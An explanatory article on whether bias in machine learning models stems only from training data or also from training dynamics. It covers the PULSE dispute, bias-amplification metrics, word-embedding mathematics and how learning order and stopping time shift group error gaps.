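# Whether training dynamics, and not only training data, determine model bias

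## What the dispute is about and how bias is measured

Bias in a machine learning model is a systematic skew in what the model predicts or produces, often along lines of gender or race. Models learn from examples, largely text and photographs that people have put online, and these examples are skewed too. English sentences about nurses mostly use female words, and web photographs show more men than women beside keyboards. A model trained on such examples tends to repeat the pattern. The skew in the examples is called data bias, and the matching skew in the model's behaviour is called output bias. The two often differ in size, and researchers disagree about how much of the output bias comes from the data and how much from the training.

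The simplest position is that a model merely reflects its data. People who hold it usually conclude that the remedy is better data. Their critics answer that the choices people make when designing and training a model can also increase or reduce any skew in the data.

### The argument over PULSE

The disagreement became a public quarrel in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, objected that experts had long rejected the idea that bias comes from data alone. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* quotes the message of a tutorial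 she had just given: "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math." LeCun replied that he had never meant data were the only cause. According to Andrey Kurenkov's chronology in The Gradient, LeCun claimed that data are the primary source of bias in most modern systems, and clearly the source in PULSE.

Whether he was right in this case depends on how PULSE works. It searches the outputs of an existing face generator, StyleGAN, for an invented face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size, so the added detail is not recovered from the picture. StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The faces could therefore have come out white because of the photographs, the generator or the search.

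The Duke team added a section on this to their paper, *PULSE* (2020). They changed the region the program searches and restarted the search from many random points. Neither seemed to matter, though they gave no figures for either. They blamed StyleGAN, citing a count in which 72.6% of its faces were white. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)...* (2020) that he got more varied faces from the same generator and the same blurred image of Obama just by starting the search from different places.

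Later experiments support LeCun's case more strongly for the generator than for the whole system that people were using. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, trained a newer StyleGAN on sets of 12,000 faces in which 20, 50 or 80% of the people appeared Black. Each time, the generated faces kept the training proportions, within sampling error. The same held for FFHQ, where annotators judged 69% of a sample of 1,000 faces to be white and 4% Black. But users of such generators commonly apply truncation, a setting that pulls every output towards the average face to improve quality. Strong truncation reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to zero. The search step can have a similar effect. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compared PULSE with a method that draws reconstructions at random, in proportion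 to how probable each one is given the blurred input. On pictures of cats and dogs, with cats in the minority, PULSE got almost all the cats wrong but relatively few of the dogs, while the random method's errors were spread far more evenly.

Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, wrote the best-known statement of the critics' position, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She calls the belief that a model only reflects its dataset "surprisingly sticky" and argues that it lets the people who design models treat bias as somebody else's job. Repairing the data, for instance by resampling, requires knowing in advance which attributes matter and having labels for them and all their proxies, which large collections of images or text rarely offer. The usual training objectives also contain no term for fairness. A designer who chooses the architecture, learning rate and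 stopping point for accuracy alone is also deciding how the model will treat rare cases, without examining the effect. Networks learn rare and difficult features late, so stopping early harms some groups more than others. Hooker also cites experiments in which compressing a model, or training it under privacy guarantees, hurt minority groups most.

Hooker agrees that the skew starts in the data, where groups are over- or under-represented, but claims that design choices amplify it. Her evidence concerns accuracy on under-represented groups, which is a different quantity from a stereotyped association or the share of white faces in a generator's output. Stinson (2025) goes further and argues that an algorithm can itself be the locus of bias, citing recommender systems and the United Kingdom's algorithmic A-level grades of 2020. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) criticizes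 the phrase "data is biased" for treating data as a static artifact, separate from the human decisions that produced it.

The data side has a sound argument that training cannot create a consistent link between women and nursing if the data contain none. In a corpus where every sentence has an exact twin with the male and female words exchanged, only the spelling of those words distinguishes the two genders. One model trained on that corpus might still lean slightly towards "she" after "nurse" because of its random starting point, but another would be just as likely to lean towards "he". A lean that recurs across models must therefore come from the data, either directly from sentences about nurses or indirectly from sentences about caring and hospitals. This argument establishes where the direction of a bias comes from, but not what determines its size.

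### What happens in training

A neural network is a rule for turning an input into an output, with many adjustable values called parameters. A language model, for example, takes the beginning of a sentence and gives a probability for every possible next word. To train it, engineers need a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. The usual loss for one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.22 if the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1.

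Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the optimiser is the rule for turning gradients into steps. A random seed fixes the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. A training run is one execution of the whole procedure, with its seed, data order, optimiser and stopping point. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during the run. Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining, by far the larger stage, uses general text and produces a base model. Post-training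 then uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn the base model into an assistant.

This loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so "the model reflects the data" is a sensible first guess. Suppose 80 of 100 training sentences about a nurse continue with "she" and 20 with "he", and the model has no other clue. If it gives "she" the probability p, its average loss is −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. Actual models can depart from the data's proportions because they stop short of the minimum, have limited capacity, and pick up other clues that correlate with gender. The way a program chooses words from the model's probabilities also matters. If it always takes the likelier word, it will write "she" every time, even though the model gives "she" a probability of only 80%.

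### Prediction within one run, and change between runs

Two different questions hide in the phrase "bias comes from the data", and people often run them together:

- (a) Does a statistic of the data predict which concepts a given trained model is biased on?
- (b) Does the output bias change when the data stay fixed and the training changes?

A study of prediction, question (a), takes one model and many concepts, such as a hundred occupations. It plots each occupation's output bias against its data bias, fits a straight line, and reports R², the fraction of the variation in output bias that the line accounts for. A high R² shows that data bias predicts output bias well across the occupations in that model, but it doesn't prove that the data determine the bias.

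Suppose women appear in 55, 60 and 70% of the training sentences about three occupations. One training run produces a model whose outputs show women 55, 60 and 70% of the time. Another run on the same sentences, with different settings, gives 60, 70 and 90%. The data predict the outputs perfectly in both models, so R² is 1 both times, but in the second model every occupation is twice as far from an even split as it is in the data. All the concepts in such a test come from the same training run, so any effect the run has on all of them alike changes the slope or height of the fitted line. R² measures only how closely the points follow that line. A high R² is therefore compatible with strong amplification, if the slope is greater than one. It also gives no information about question (b), because answering that requires training at least twice on the same data.

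A low R² also does not show that training created the bias, because a noisy measurement or a badly chosen data statistic would lower it too. When researchers report that co-occurrence explains 60 to 70% of the bias in some image models, they are answering question (a), and the remaining 30 to 40% is not a measure of what training contributed.

### Measuring the skew on each side

On the data side most studies begin with co-occurrence: how often two words, or a word and an image attribute, turn up in the same sentence or example. The plainest statistic is a share, such as the percentage of nurse sentences that mention a woman. A share ignores how common women are in the corpus as a whole. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for that by comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

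PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

Zero means no association, and each additional unit doubles the ratio. The invented counts below cover 1,000 training sentences, each about one woman or one man, and 1,000 sentences from a model trained on them.

| | Woman | Man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, nurse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Training data, other occupations | 320 | 580 | 900 |
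| Model output, nurse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model output, other occupations | 310 | 590 | 900 |

In the training data, women make up 80% of the nurses. The probability of "nurse" and "woman" together is 0.08. If the two were unrelated, it would be 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the PMI is log₂ (0.08 / 0.04) = 1. For "nurse" and "man", the PMI is log₂ (0.02 / 0.06), or about −1.58. In the output, women make up 90% of the nurses, so their share is amplified by 0.10. The PMI of "nurse" and "woman" rises to log₂ (0.09 / 0.04), or about 1.17, an amplification of 0.17. The two amplification figures describe the same change in different units, and comparing data with output makes sense only if both are measured in the same unit.

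Output bias takes more forms. For a generator, one can count the outputs, as in the table. Older work on language often examined a model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether one set of words, such as career words, lies closer to male words than to female ones, relative to a contrasting set, such as family words. Each word's score is its average cosine similarity (how nearly two embeddings point the same way) to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. WEAT then takes the difference between the two sets' average scores and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores.

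Benchmarks for whole language models, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50% means no preference. For classifiers, another measure is the group error gap, such as the difference between the shares of qualified women and qualified men that a hiring system wrongly rejects.

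### Amplification in image labelling

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) were the first to show, in *Men Also Like Shopping*, that a trained image-labelling model could be more biased than its training data. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity and who performs it. In the training set, 67% of the cooking pictures showed a woman cooking. On new cooking pictures, the trained model labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time. The model scored activity and gender jointly, so a kitchen in the picture could raise the score for "woman" even when the person was hard to make out.

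Zhao and colleagues defined the bias of an activity towards a gender as that gender's share of the activity's pictures. To measure amplification, they took the gender each activity favoured, subtracted its share in the training data from its share in the predictions, and averaged the differences. The mean was 0.050 across 212 activities, and 0.072 for activities in which one gender already had a share of at least 70%. For 66 everyday objects in COCO, another photograph collection, it was 0.036. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, though about two thirds of the objects did. The team also adjusted the predictions, without retraining, to keep gender shares near their training values. On the test pictures, this removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

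This was evidence that output bias can exceed data bias. It was not yet evidence on question (b), because the paper used one kind of model for each dataset and left open whether other models would amplify bias more or less. The measure also reflects a choice about what counts as a fault. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that the measure's baseline is the data rather than equality, so a model that exactly reproduces a lopsided dataset has no amplification.

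Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in the 2017 measure. One was that it counted only positive associations, so it could give very different scores to equal distortions. In their example, 40 of the 50 people in one group do a task, and 10 of the 50 in the other group do. A model that misses all 10 people who do the task in the second group scores 0.20, while a model that wrongly predicts that the remaining 10 people in the first group do it scores 0.033.

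It also did not adjust for how common each group was. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven pictures, so the old measure classed ovens as male, although men appear with ovens less often than their overall share would predict (a PMI of about −0.3). The trained model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the data did, and the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

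The remaining fault was that it merged two kinds of error. A model may see a man and wrongly report a keyboard, or see a keyboard and wrongly report a man. The replacement measure keeps them apart. For each pair of a group and a task it computes one of two differences:

- group to task: P(task predicted | group present) − P(task present | group present)
- task to group: P(group predicted | task present) − P(group present | task present)

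This measure reverses the sign for pairs that occur together less often than chance in the training data, then averages over all pairs. For keyboards, the old measure had shown the male share rising from 0.70 to 0.83. Separating the two directions showed that the model under-reported keyboards in pictures of men and over-reported men in pictures with keyboards (0.78 against a true 0.70), so the amplification came from predicting gender. *DPA* (2024), a later metric, keeps the same two directions.

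Another check in the same paper gives reason for caution about amplification figures. The 2017 COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off score for "man" so that the totals matched, amplification on the old measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of the average amplification had come from labelling slightly too many people as men overall, which the new cut-off corrected without changing the trained parameters. But a network that they trained themselves on COCO, with cut-offs set the same way, still showed some amplification. Its task-to-group figure was 0.027, and rose to 0.049 when they masked out the people and left only the surroundings visible. The group-to-task figure was close to zero throughout.

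They also trained three network architectures five times each on celebrity photographs. The architectures ranked in the same order by accuracy every time, but amplification varied too much from run to run to rank them. Changing the mix of images in the training set produced differences clearly larger than that variation. This is evidence for the data side, at least among the three architectures they tried, and it also shows that a bias figure from a single run is imprecise.

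Researchers can choose different baselines when measuring a language model's bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT, an early language model, fill in pronouns and occupations. For the same outputs, task-to-group amplification was 0.137 against a baseline of equal numbers, 0.037 against counts from Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 against United States labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia figure, which is small, compares bias in the outputs with bias in the training data.

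### When measures of output bias disagree

A study's choice of output bias measure would matter little if the measures rose and fell together. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made word embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, then strengthened or weakened the bias by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors in the finished embeddings. Each time, they measured the bias inside the embeddings with WEAT and the group error gap in a system built on them. Some of these systems performed coreference resolution, which here meant working out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

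No relationship between the two measures held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. In English hate speech, the correlation with the gap in detection rates was positive when the team had altered the embeddings and negative when they had altered the text. One incidental result bears on question (b), because the choice of algorithm reversed the direction of an error gap. Before any alteration, and with the same tweets as training text, fastText gave a detector whose precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower. This is compatible with the argument about nurses, which concerns associations between words, because an error gap also depends on how well a particular system handles each group's examples.

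Later work has qualified the finding without overturning it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests, so that both measures concerned the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed at little or nothing for hate speech, so mismatched word lists explain only part of the disagreement. Stereotype scores have similar problems. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its review of this literature that different tests of a model's internal associations can disagree, and that a score can change while the model's behaviour in use does not. A stereotype score can also fall as the model's general command of language changes, so it is hard to know what has improved. Even in coreference, where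 the measures agree best, the 2024 reanalysis found that systems built on embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combined measure of accuracy, between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

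## Word embeddings, where word counts nearly fix the bias

The case that training data determines model bias is strongest for word embeddings. They depend on the training text almost entirely through a table of word counts, and the mathematics connecting those counts to the trained model is short enough to write out.

Each word's list of numbers, called its vector, typically has about 300 entries. The training program adjusts these numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. For example, "Toronto" is near "Melbourne" because people write similar things about both cities. One common program, word2vec, works through the text a few words at a time. Another, GloVe, first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then fits the vectors to the counts.

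### How the association test finds stereotypes

Psychologists measure stereotypes with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they pair words. Most people pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones faster than the other way round. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) replaced speed with the closeness of two vectors to create WEAT, the association test described above. They took their word lists from the psychologists and applied the test to an existing GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.

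The word vectors contained every stereotype tested. On a scale that ends at 2, the effect was 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasantness more than insects, 1.41 for associating European American names with pleasantness more than African American names, and 1.81 for associating men's names with careers and women's with family. The vectors also contained accurate information about the world. Across 50 occupations, the association of an occupation's name with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among its American workers.

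In a draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), the same researchers stated the data side's position without qualification: "bias is the regularities discovered". On this view, even an unbiased algorithm will pick up bias from any data that contain it. But they compared the embeddings with psychological experiments and labour statistics, not with counts from the training text. The published paper notes that embeddings substantially amplify the signal in raw co-occurrence, and that earlier pilot studies with raw counts gave much weaker results.

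### From counts to vectors

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derives the optimal vectors for skip-gram with negative sampling, the most popular form of word2vec. This method gives every word two vectors, w for when it is the word in focus and c for when it is a neighbour, or context. For each real pair of neighbours in the text, the method creates k false pairs by drawing contexts at random, in proportion to how common they are, and learns to tell real pairs from false ones. It scores a pair by the dot product x = w·c, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns this score into a probability that the pair is real.

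Write #(w,c) for the number of times a pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) for the totals of each word, and |D| for the number of pairs overall. During training the pair comes up R = #(w,c) times as a real pair and, on average, F = k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times as a false one. The part of the objective that depends on this pair is

R log σ(x) + F log σ(−x)

Training tries to make this as large as possible. Its slope is R σ(−x) − F σ(x), which is zero at the maximum, so σ(x)/σ(−x) = R/F. The left side is equal to e^x. Taking logarithms gives

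w·c = log (R/F) = log [ #(w,c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

Now compare the score of "nurse" in the context "woman" with its score in the context "man". When one is subtracted from the other, log k cancels, and so does the overall frequency of "nurse". What remains is

log [ P(nurse | woman) / P(nurse | man) ]

In the invented corpus of the previous section, 80 of the 400 sentences about women and 20 of the 600 about men concern a nurse. A sentence about women is therefore 6 times as likely to concern a nurse, and the gap between the scores is ln 6, or about 1.79. Every run that reaches the optimum has this same gap, regardless of the random seed, the order of the sentences or the learning rate.

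However, WEAT compares word vectors with each other, not with context vectors, and the optimum does not determine those word-to-word comparisons. Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to match would leave every product w·c unchanged. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, removed this ambiguity by assuming that the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors. The position of "nurse" along the line from "man" to "woman" is then the same log ratio, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on "nurse". Under these conditions the bias is a function of the counts.

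If so, it should be possible to measure bias directly from the counts, without an embedding. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) proposed such a measure, based on PMI. It performed about as well as GloVe and skip-gram on the tests of occupations and first names that Caliskan and colleagues had used.

### Removing articles and retraining

A stricter test is to change the text and see whether the bias changes by the predicted amount. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* using GloVe, which fits its vectors to the logarithms of the counts. Deleting an article subtracts its word pairs from the table of counts. The team estimated the resulting change in each word vector with an influence function, a formula for how the optimum of a loss moves when the data change slightly. They held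 the context vectors fixed so they could treat each word separately, which made the calculation feasible for every article.

The researchers used 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million from the *New York Times*. On each corpus they ran two tests of word associations, one between science or the arts and men or women, and the other between musical instruments or weapons and pleasant or unpleasant words. For each test they ranked the articles by their estimated effect on the result, deleted sets of 10 to 10,000 of the most influential ones, and trained five new embeddings on the remaining articles.

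The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the outcomes, with r² between 0.986 and 0.997. The design raised these figures, since each outcome is an average over five runs and the team had chosen the sets for their large effects. The estimates were also too small when a deletion reversed the bias. As a control, the team deleted random sets, and only 2 of 36 changed the bias significantly, compared with 38 of the 40 chosen sets. Deleting 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of the total, reversed the link between men and science.

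Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the link, while "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Many contained "astronomy" or "hers", which were among the rarest words in the test. A few articles can change a rare word's vector substantially. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words.

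This explains why a simpler use of the counts did much worse. The team measured the bias directly in a table of positive PMI values, without training an embedding, and the result agreed only moderately with GloVe's (r² = 0.725 over 2,000 random sets of words). Deleting the ten Wikipedia articles that looked most influential in that table reduced the embedding's bias by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the influence function picked out. The data determined the change in bias very closely, but only through the whole table of counts and the way GloVe compresses it.

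The experiment varied the text and kept the training method the same, so it does not test question (b), though one of its measurements is relevant. Ten embeddings trained on the same *Times* articles with different seeds had an average science bias of 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12. That variation was large enough to hide the effect of deleting any single article.

### Too few dimensions

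Levy and Goldberg's result requires vectors long enough for every product w·c to take its ideal value independently of the others. Their vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions. With five false pairs for each real one, the trained model's objective was 36% away from the optimum at 500 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. When the vectors cannot fit every pair, the objective gives more weight to frequent pairs, so the model fits rare ones less accurately.

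Ethayarajh and colleagues examined how this affects gender bias in a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia. For each word, they compared the gender association in the trained vectors with the one that a perfect fit to the counts would give. In the table, negative numbers indicate a female association, and the group figures are averages of absolute values.

| | Expected from the corpus | In the embedding |
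|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

On average, the neutral words hardly changed, while the stereotyped ones became almost twice as gendered. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because converting counts into the embedding's units requires two estimated constants. But a wrong constant would also have inflated the figures for the neutral words, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups.

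Their explanation is that words become similar both by occurring together and by sharing neighbours. "Nurse" can move towards "woman" because both occur near the same other words, even in sentences that do not mention women. With few dimensions, the embedding cannot keep these indirect links separate from the direct ones. The amplification therefore starts from patterns in the text, but its size depends on how much the vectors compress them.

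### Word frequency

WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under the same ideal conditions, a perfectly neutral word scores zero only if the male and female words in the test are equally common. In English Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

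*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini et al., 2023) tested how much this matters by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia at random, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its associations. Embeddings trained on five shuffled versions still made common words look male, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. A measure based on PMI showed only a slight male lean, roughly the same at all frequencies.

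This is compatible with the argument that a consistent lean must come from the data, because the shuffled text still had over three times as many uses of "he" as "she". But the embeddings turned a difference in how often people mention men and women into an apparent association between men and unrelated words.

A companion paper by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of "he" alone by deleting random sentences that contained it. The remaining sentences used "he" in the same kinds of context as before. Yet when "he" became rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female in GloVe than "hostess" did. The pattern also depended on the training algorithm. In fastText every group of words shifted towards female, whereas in skip-gram only the most common words did. On shuffled text, frequency affected similarity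 in all 78 combinations of algorithm and settings that the team tried. The effect also appeared when they replaced cosine similarity with ordinary distance. In skip-gram the distortion grew with each pass through the text.

### Training time

The PMI formula describes an endpoint, so it cannot show what an embedding looks like on the way there. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved for the whole course of training in a close relative of word2vec. They replaced the loss with a polynomial approximation, used one vector per word instead of two, and weighted the word pairs so that errors on all of them counted equally. The products of the vectors then approach a table with the entries

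M(i,j) = [ P(i,j) − P(i)P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i,j) + P(i)P(j) ]

This is the difference between actual and chance co-occurrence, divided by their average. For "nurse" and "woman" in the invented corpus, it is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69 in natural logarithms. But for words that never occur together, M is −2 and PMI is minus infinity.

Such a table is a sum of separate patterns across the vocabulary, each with its own strength λ. Starting from small random vectors, the embedding learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. If a pattern's initial size is s², it emerges after a time of about

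τ = (1/λ) × ln (λ/s²)

With s² = 0.0001, a pattern of strength 10 takes 1.2 units of time to learn, and one of strength 1 takes 9.2. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. Stopping training early leaves the weaker patterns out altogether, and in this theory it has the same effect as using shorter vectors.

The simplified model scored 65% on a standard set of word analogies, against 68% for word2vec. Compressing the PMI table directly to the same number of dimensions gave only 8%. According to Karkada and colleagues, the unrestricted optimum is very far from where training ends up because the loss is almost flat over a wide region. Levy and Goldberg's formula therefore describes the optimum exactly but poorly approximates the vectors that people use.

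Karkada and colleagues studied the differences between paired words, such as "man" and "woman", which tests of gender bias also rely on, but they did not measure stereotypes. A few strong patterns accounted for most of such a difference. During training, the embedding first picked up these informative patterns and later added more and more noise. The measured size of a stereotype should therefore depend on when training stops, even if the text stays the same. One can still calculate the result in advance from the counts, the vector length, the weighting and the stopping time.

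The order of learning also depends on more than the text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified model of next-word prediction. The model learned the patterns in sequence with an ordinary squared loss, but all at the same time with a suitably weighted version of that loss.

### What larger models lack

These calculations work because an embedding is nearly linear. Its score for two words is a single product of two vectors, and each word has the same vector in every sentence. A modern language model passes its input through many nonlinear layers, so its prediction after "nurse" depends on the whole preceding passage. GloVe is trained only on counts of word pairs, which leave out much of what a language model can learn from text, such as word order.

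An embedding also has one objective throughout, while an assistant goes through post-training with different data and objectives. GloVe typically makes a hundred or more passes over its table, which brings it close enough to a minimum for the influence function to work, whereas developers of large language models usually stop training while the loss is still falling.

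## How the order of learning changes a skew in the data

The word embeddings in the previous section picked up strong patterns in the text before weak ones, so stopping early left the weak ones out. Neural networks in general similarly tend to fit common patterns before rare ones, because gradient descent lowers the average loss over all the examples, and a common pattern affects that average more. A network's bias therefore depends partly on when training stops.

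### A worked example with two features

The effect already appears in a model with only two weights. Suppose nine tenths of the training examples carry feature 1 and the other tenth carry feature 2. The correct output is 1 for every example. The model's output is w₁ for an example with feature 1 and w₂ for an example with feature 2. Both weights start at zero, and both should end at 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the average over the data is

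L = ½ [ 0.9 (1 − w₁)² + 0.1 (1 − w₂)² ]

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It moves each weight at a speed equal to minus the slope of L:

dw₁/dt = 0.9 (1 − w₁)  and  dw₂/dt = 0.1 (1 − w₂)

Each weight approaches 1 at a rate proportional to the distance it still has to go, and that rate is nine times higher for the common feature. The solutions are

w₁ = 1 − exp(−0.9t)  and  w₂ = 1 − exp(−0.1t)

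The error on each kind of example is 1 minus the weight, so the gap between the two errors is w₁ − w₂.

| Time t | w₁ (90% of examples) | w₂ (10% of examples) | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The data keep the same nine-to-one skew throughout, but the gap in error between the groups rises from zero to a peak of 0.68 at about t = 2.7, then shrinks back toward zero. Two runs that differ only in when they stop can therefore have very different gaps, so the answer to question (b) is yes even in this tiny model. Each group's share of the data sets how fast its error falls, so the shares and the stopping time together determine the gap exactly.

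A higher learning rate does not help the rare feature catch up. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a version of this calculation in which the fraction of the distance that remains after t steps of size α is (1 − απ)^t, where π is the feature's frequency. Steps large enough for a rare feature make training unstable for the common feature.

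A different optimiser does help. Sign descent moves every weight by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, so both weights in the example above would rise together, with no gap at any time. Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, behaves similarly because it enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients.

Kunstner and colleagues checked this on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. They grouped the words in the training text by frequency, with each group making up about a tenth of the text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare words, while Adam made progress on every group. They found the same difference with images when they added about 10,000 rare classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits.

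This weakens the general claim that networks learn frequent things first, since the size of the effect depends on the optimiser. However, Adam-like methods are not always better. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) derives training times for a very simple next-word model. With a large vocabulary, sign descent, which is similar to Adam, trains faster than gradient descent when word frequencies fall off as slowly as they do in natural language, but more slowly when they fall off more steeply.

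In deep networks, accuracy on the rare group can even fall at first. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that accuracy on the minority class dropped to 0% in the first passes through the data, because the networks assigned almost every example to the majority class. Later they fitted nearly all the training examples. The two-weight model doesn't show this drop because an example with feature 1 never changes w₂, whereas in a deep network all the examples share parameters.

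### How the favoured group can change during training

In the worked example, the common group is ahead until the very end. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) showed that which group is ahead can change during training when the data are slightly richer. They took their model of the data from *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022), which had examined only the end of training.

The data consist of two groups of points in d dimensions. Each group's points follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) around the group's centre. Each group has its own share of the examples, its own variance, Δ, which measures how widely its points spread, and its own rule for labelling a point +1 or −1. The two rules may be identical or differ slightly, as when the same exam score means something different for applicants from two school systems. The classifier is linear, so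 it multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. It learns by reducing the squared error, using a new example at every step.

The error depends on the model's weights only through four summaries. Two measure how well the weights line up with each group's rule, one measures how well they line up with the direction from one group's centre to the other's, and the last is their overall size. As the number of dimensions, d, grows, the random effects of individual examples average out, and the summaries follow differential equations that Jain and colleagues solved exactly. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions closely matched the solution.

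Consider first two groups with the same centre and nearly the same rule. Early in training the error falls faster for the group with the larger variance, in proportion to √Δ, and the groups' shares hardly matter. Later the shares do matter. With a low learning rate, the classifier ends up favouring the group with the larger value of

share × √Δ

In one of the paper's settings, the larger group has 80% of the examples and a variance of 0.1, and the smaller has 20% and a variance of 1. The smaller group's error initially falls about three times as fast. But the product of a group's share and its standard deviation is 0.25 for the larger group and 0.20 for the smaller, so the model should favour the larger group in the end. The paper's formulas give the losses below when all the weights start at zero. Time is the number of training examples divided by d.

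| Time | Loss, larger group (variance 0.1) | Loss, smaller group (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| limit | 0.54 | 0.67 |

With the same data, the model would work worse for the majority if an engineer stopped training at time 30, but worse for the minority if the engineer trained it to the end.

The lead changes because the weights start small and grow during training. A group with a large variance has large input values, so small weights are enough to bring the outputs close to +1 or −1. For a group with variance Δ, the best squared size of the weights, per dimension, is 2/(πΔ), which is 0.64 for the smaller group and 6.4 for the larger. Once the squared size passes 0.64, the smaller group's loss begins to rise while the larger group's continues to fall. The squared size settles at about 1.6, a compromise that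 depends on the groups' shares of the data. A penalty on large weights can therefore leave the high-variance group ahead at the end, as Jain and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. High learning rates add more to the final error of the high-variance group than to that of the low-variance group.

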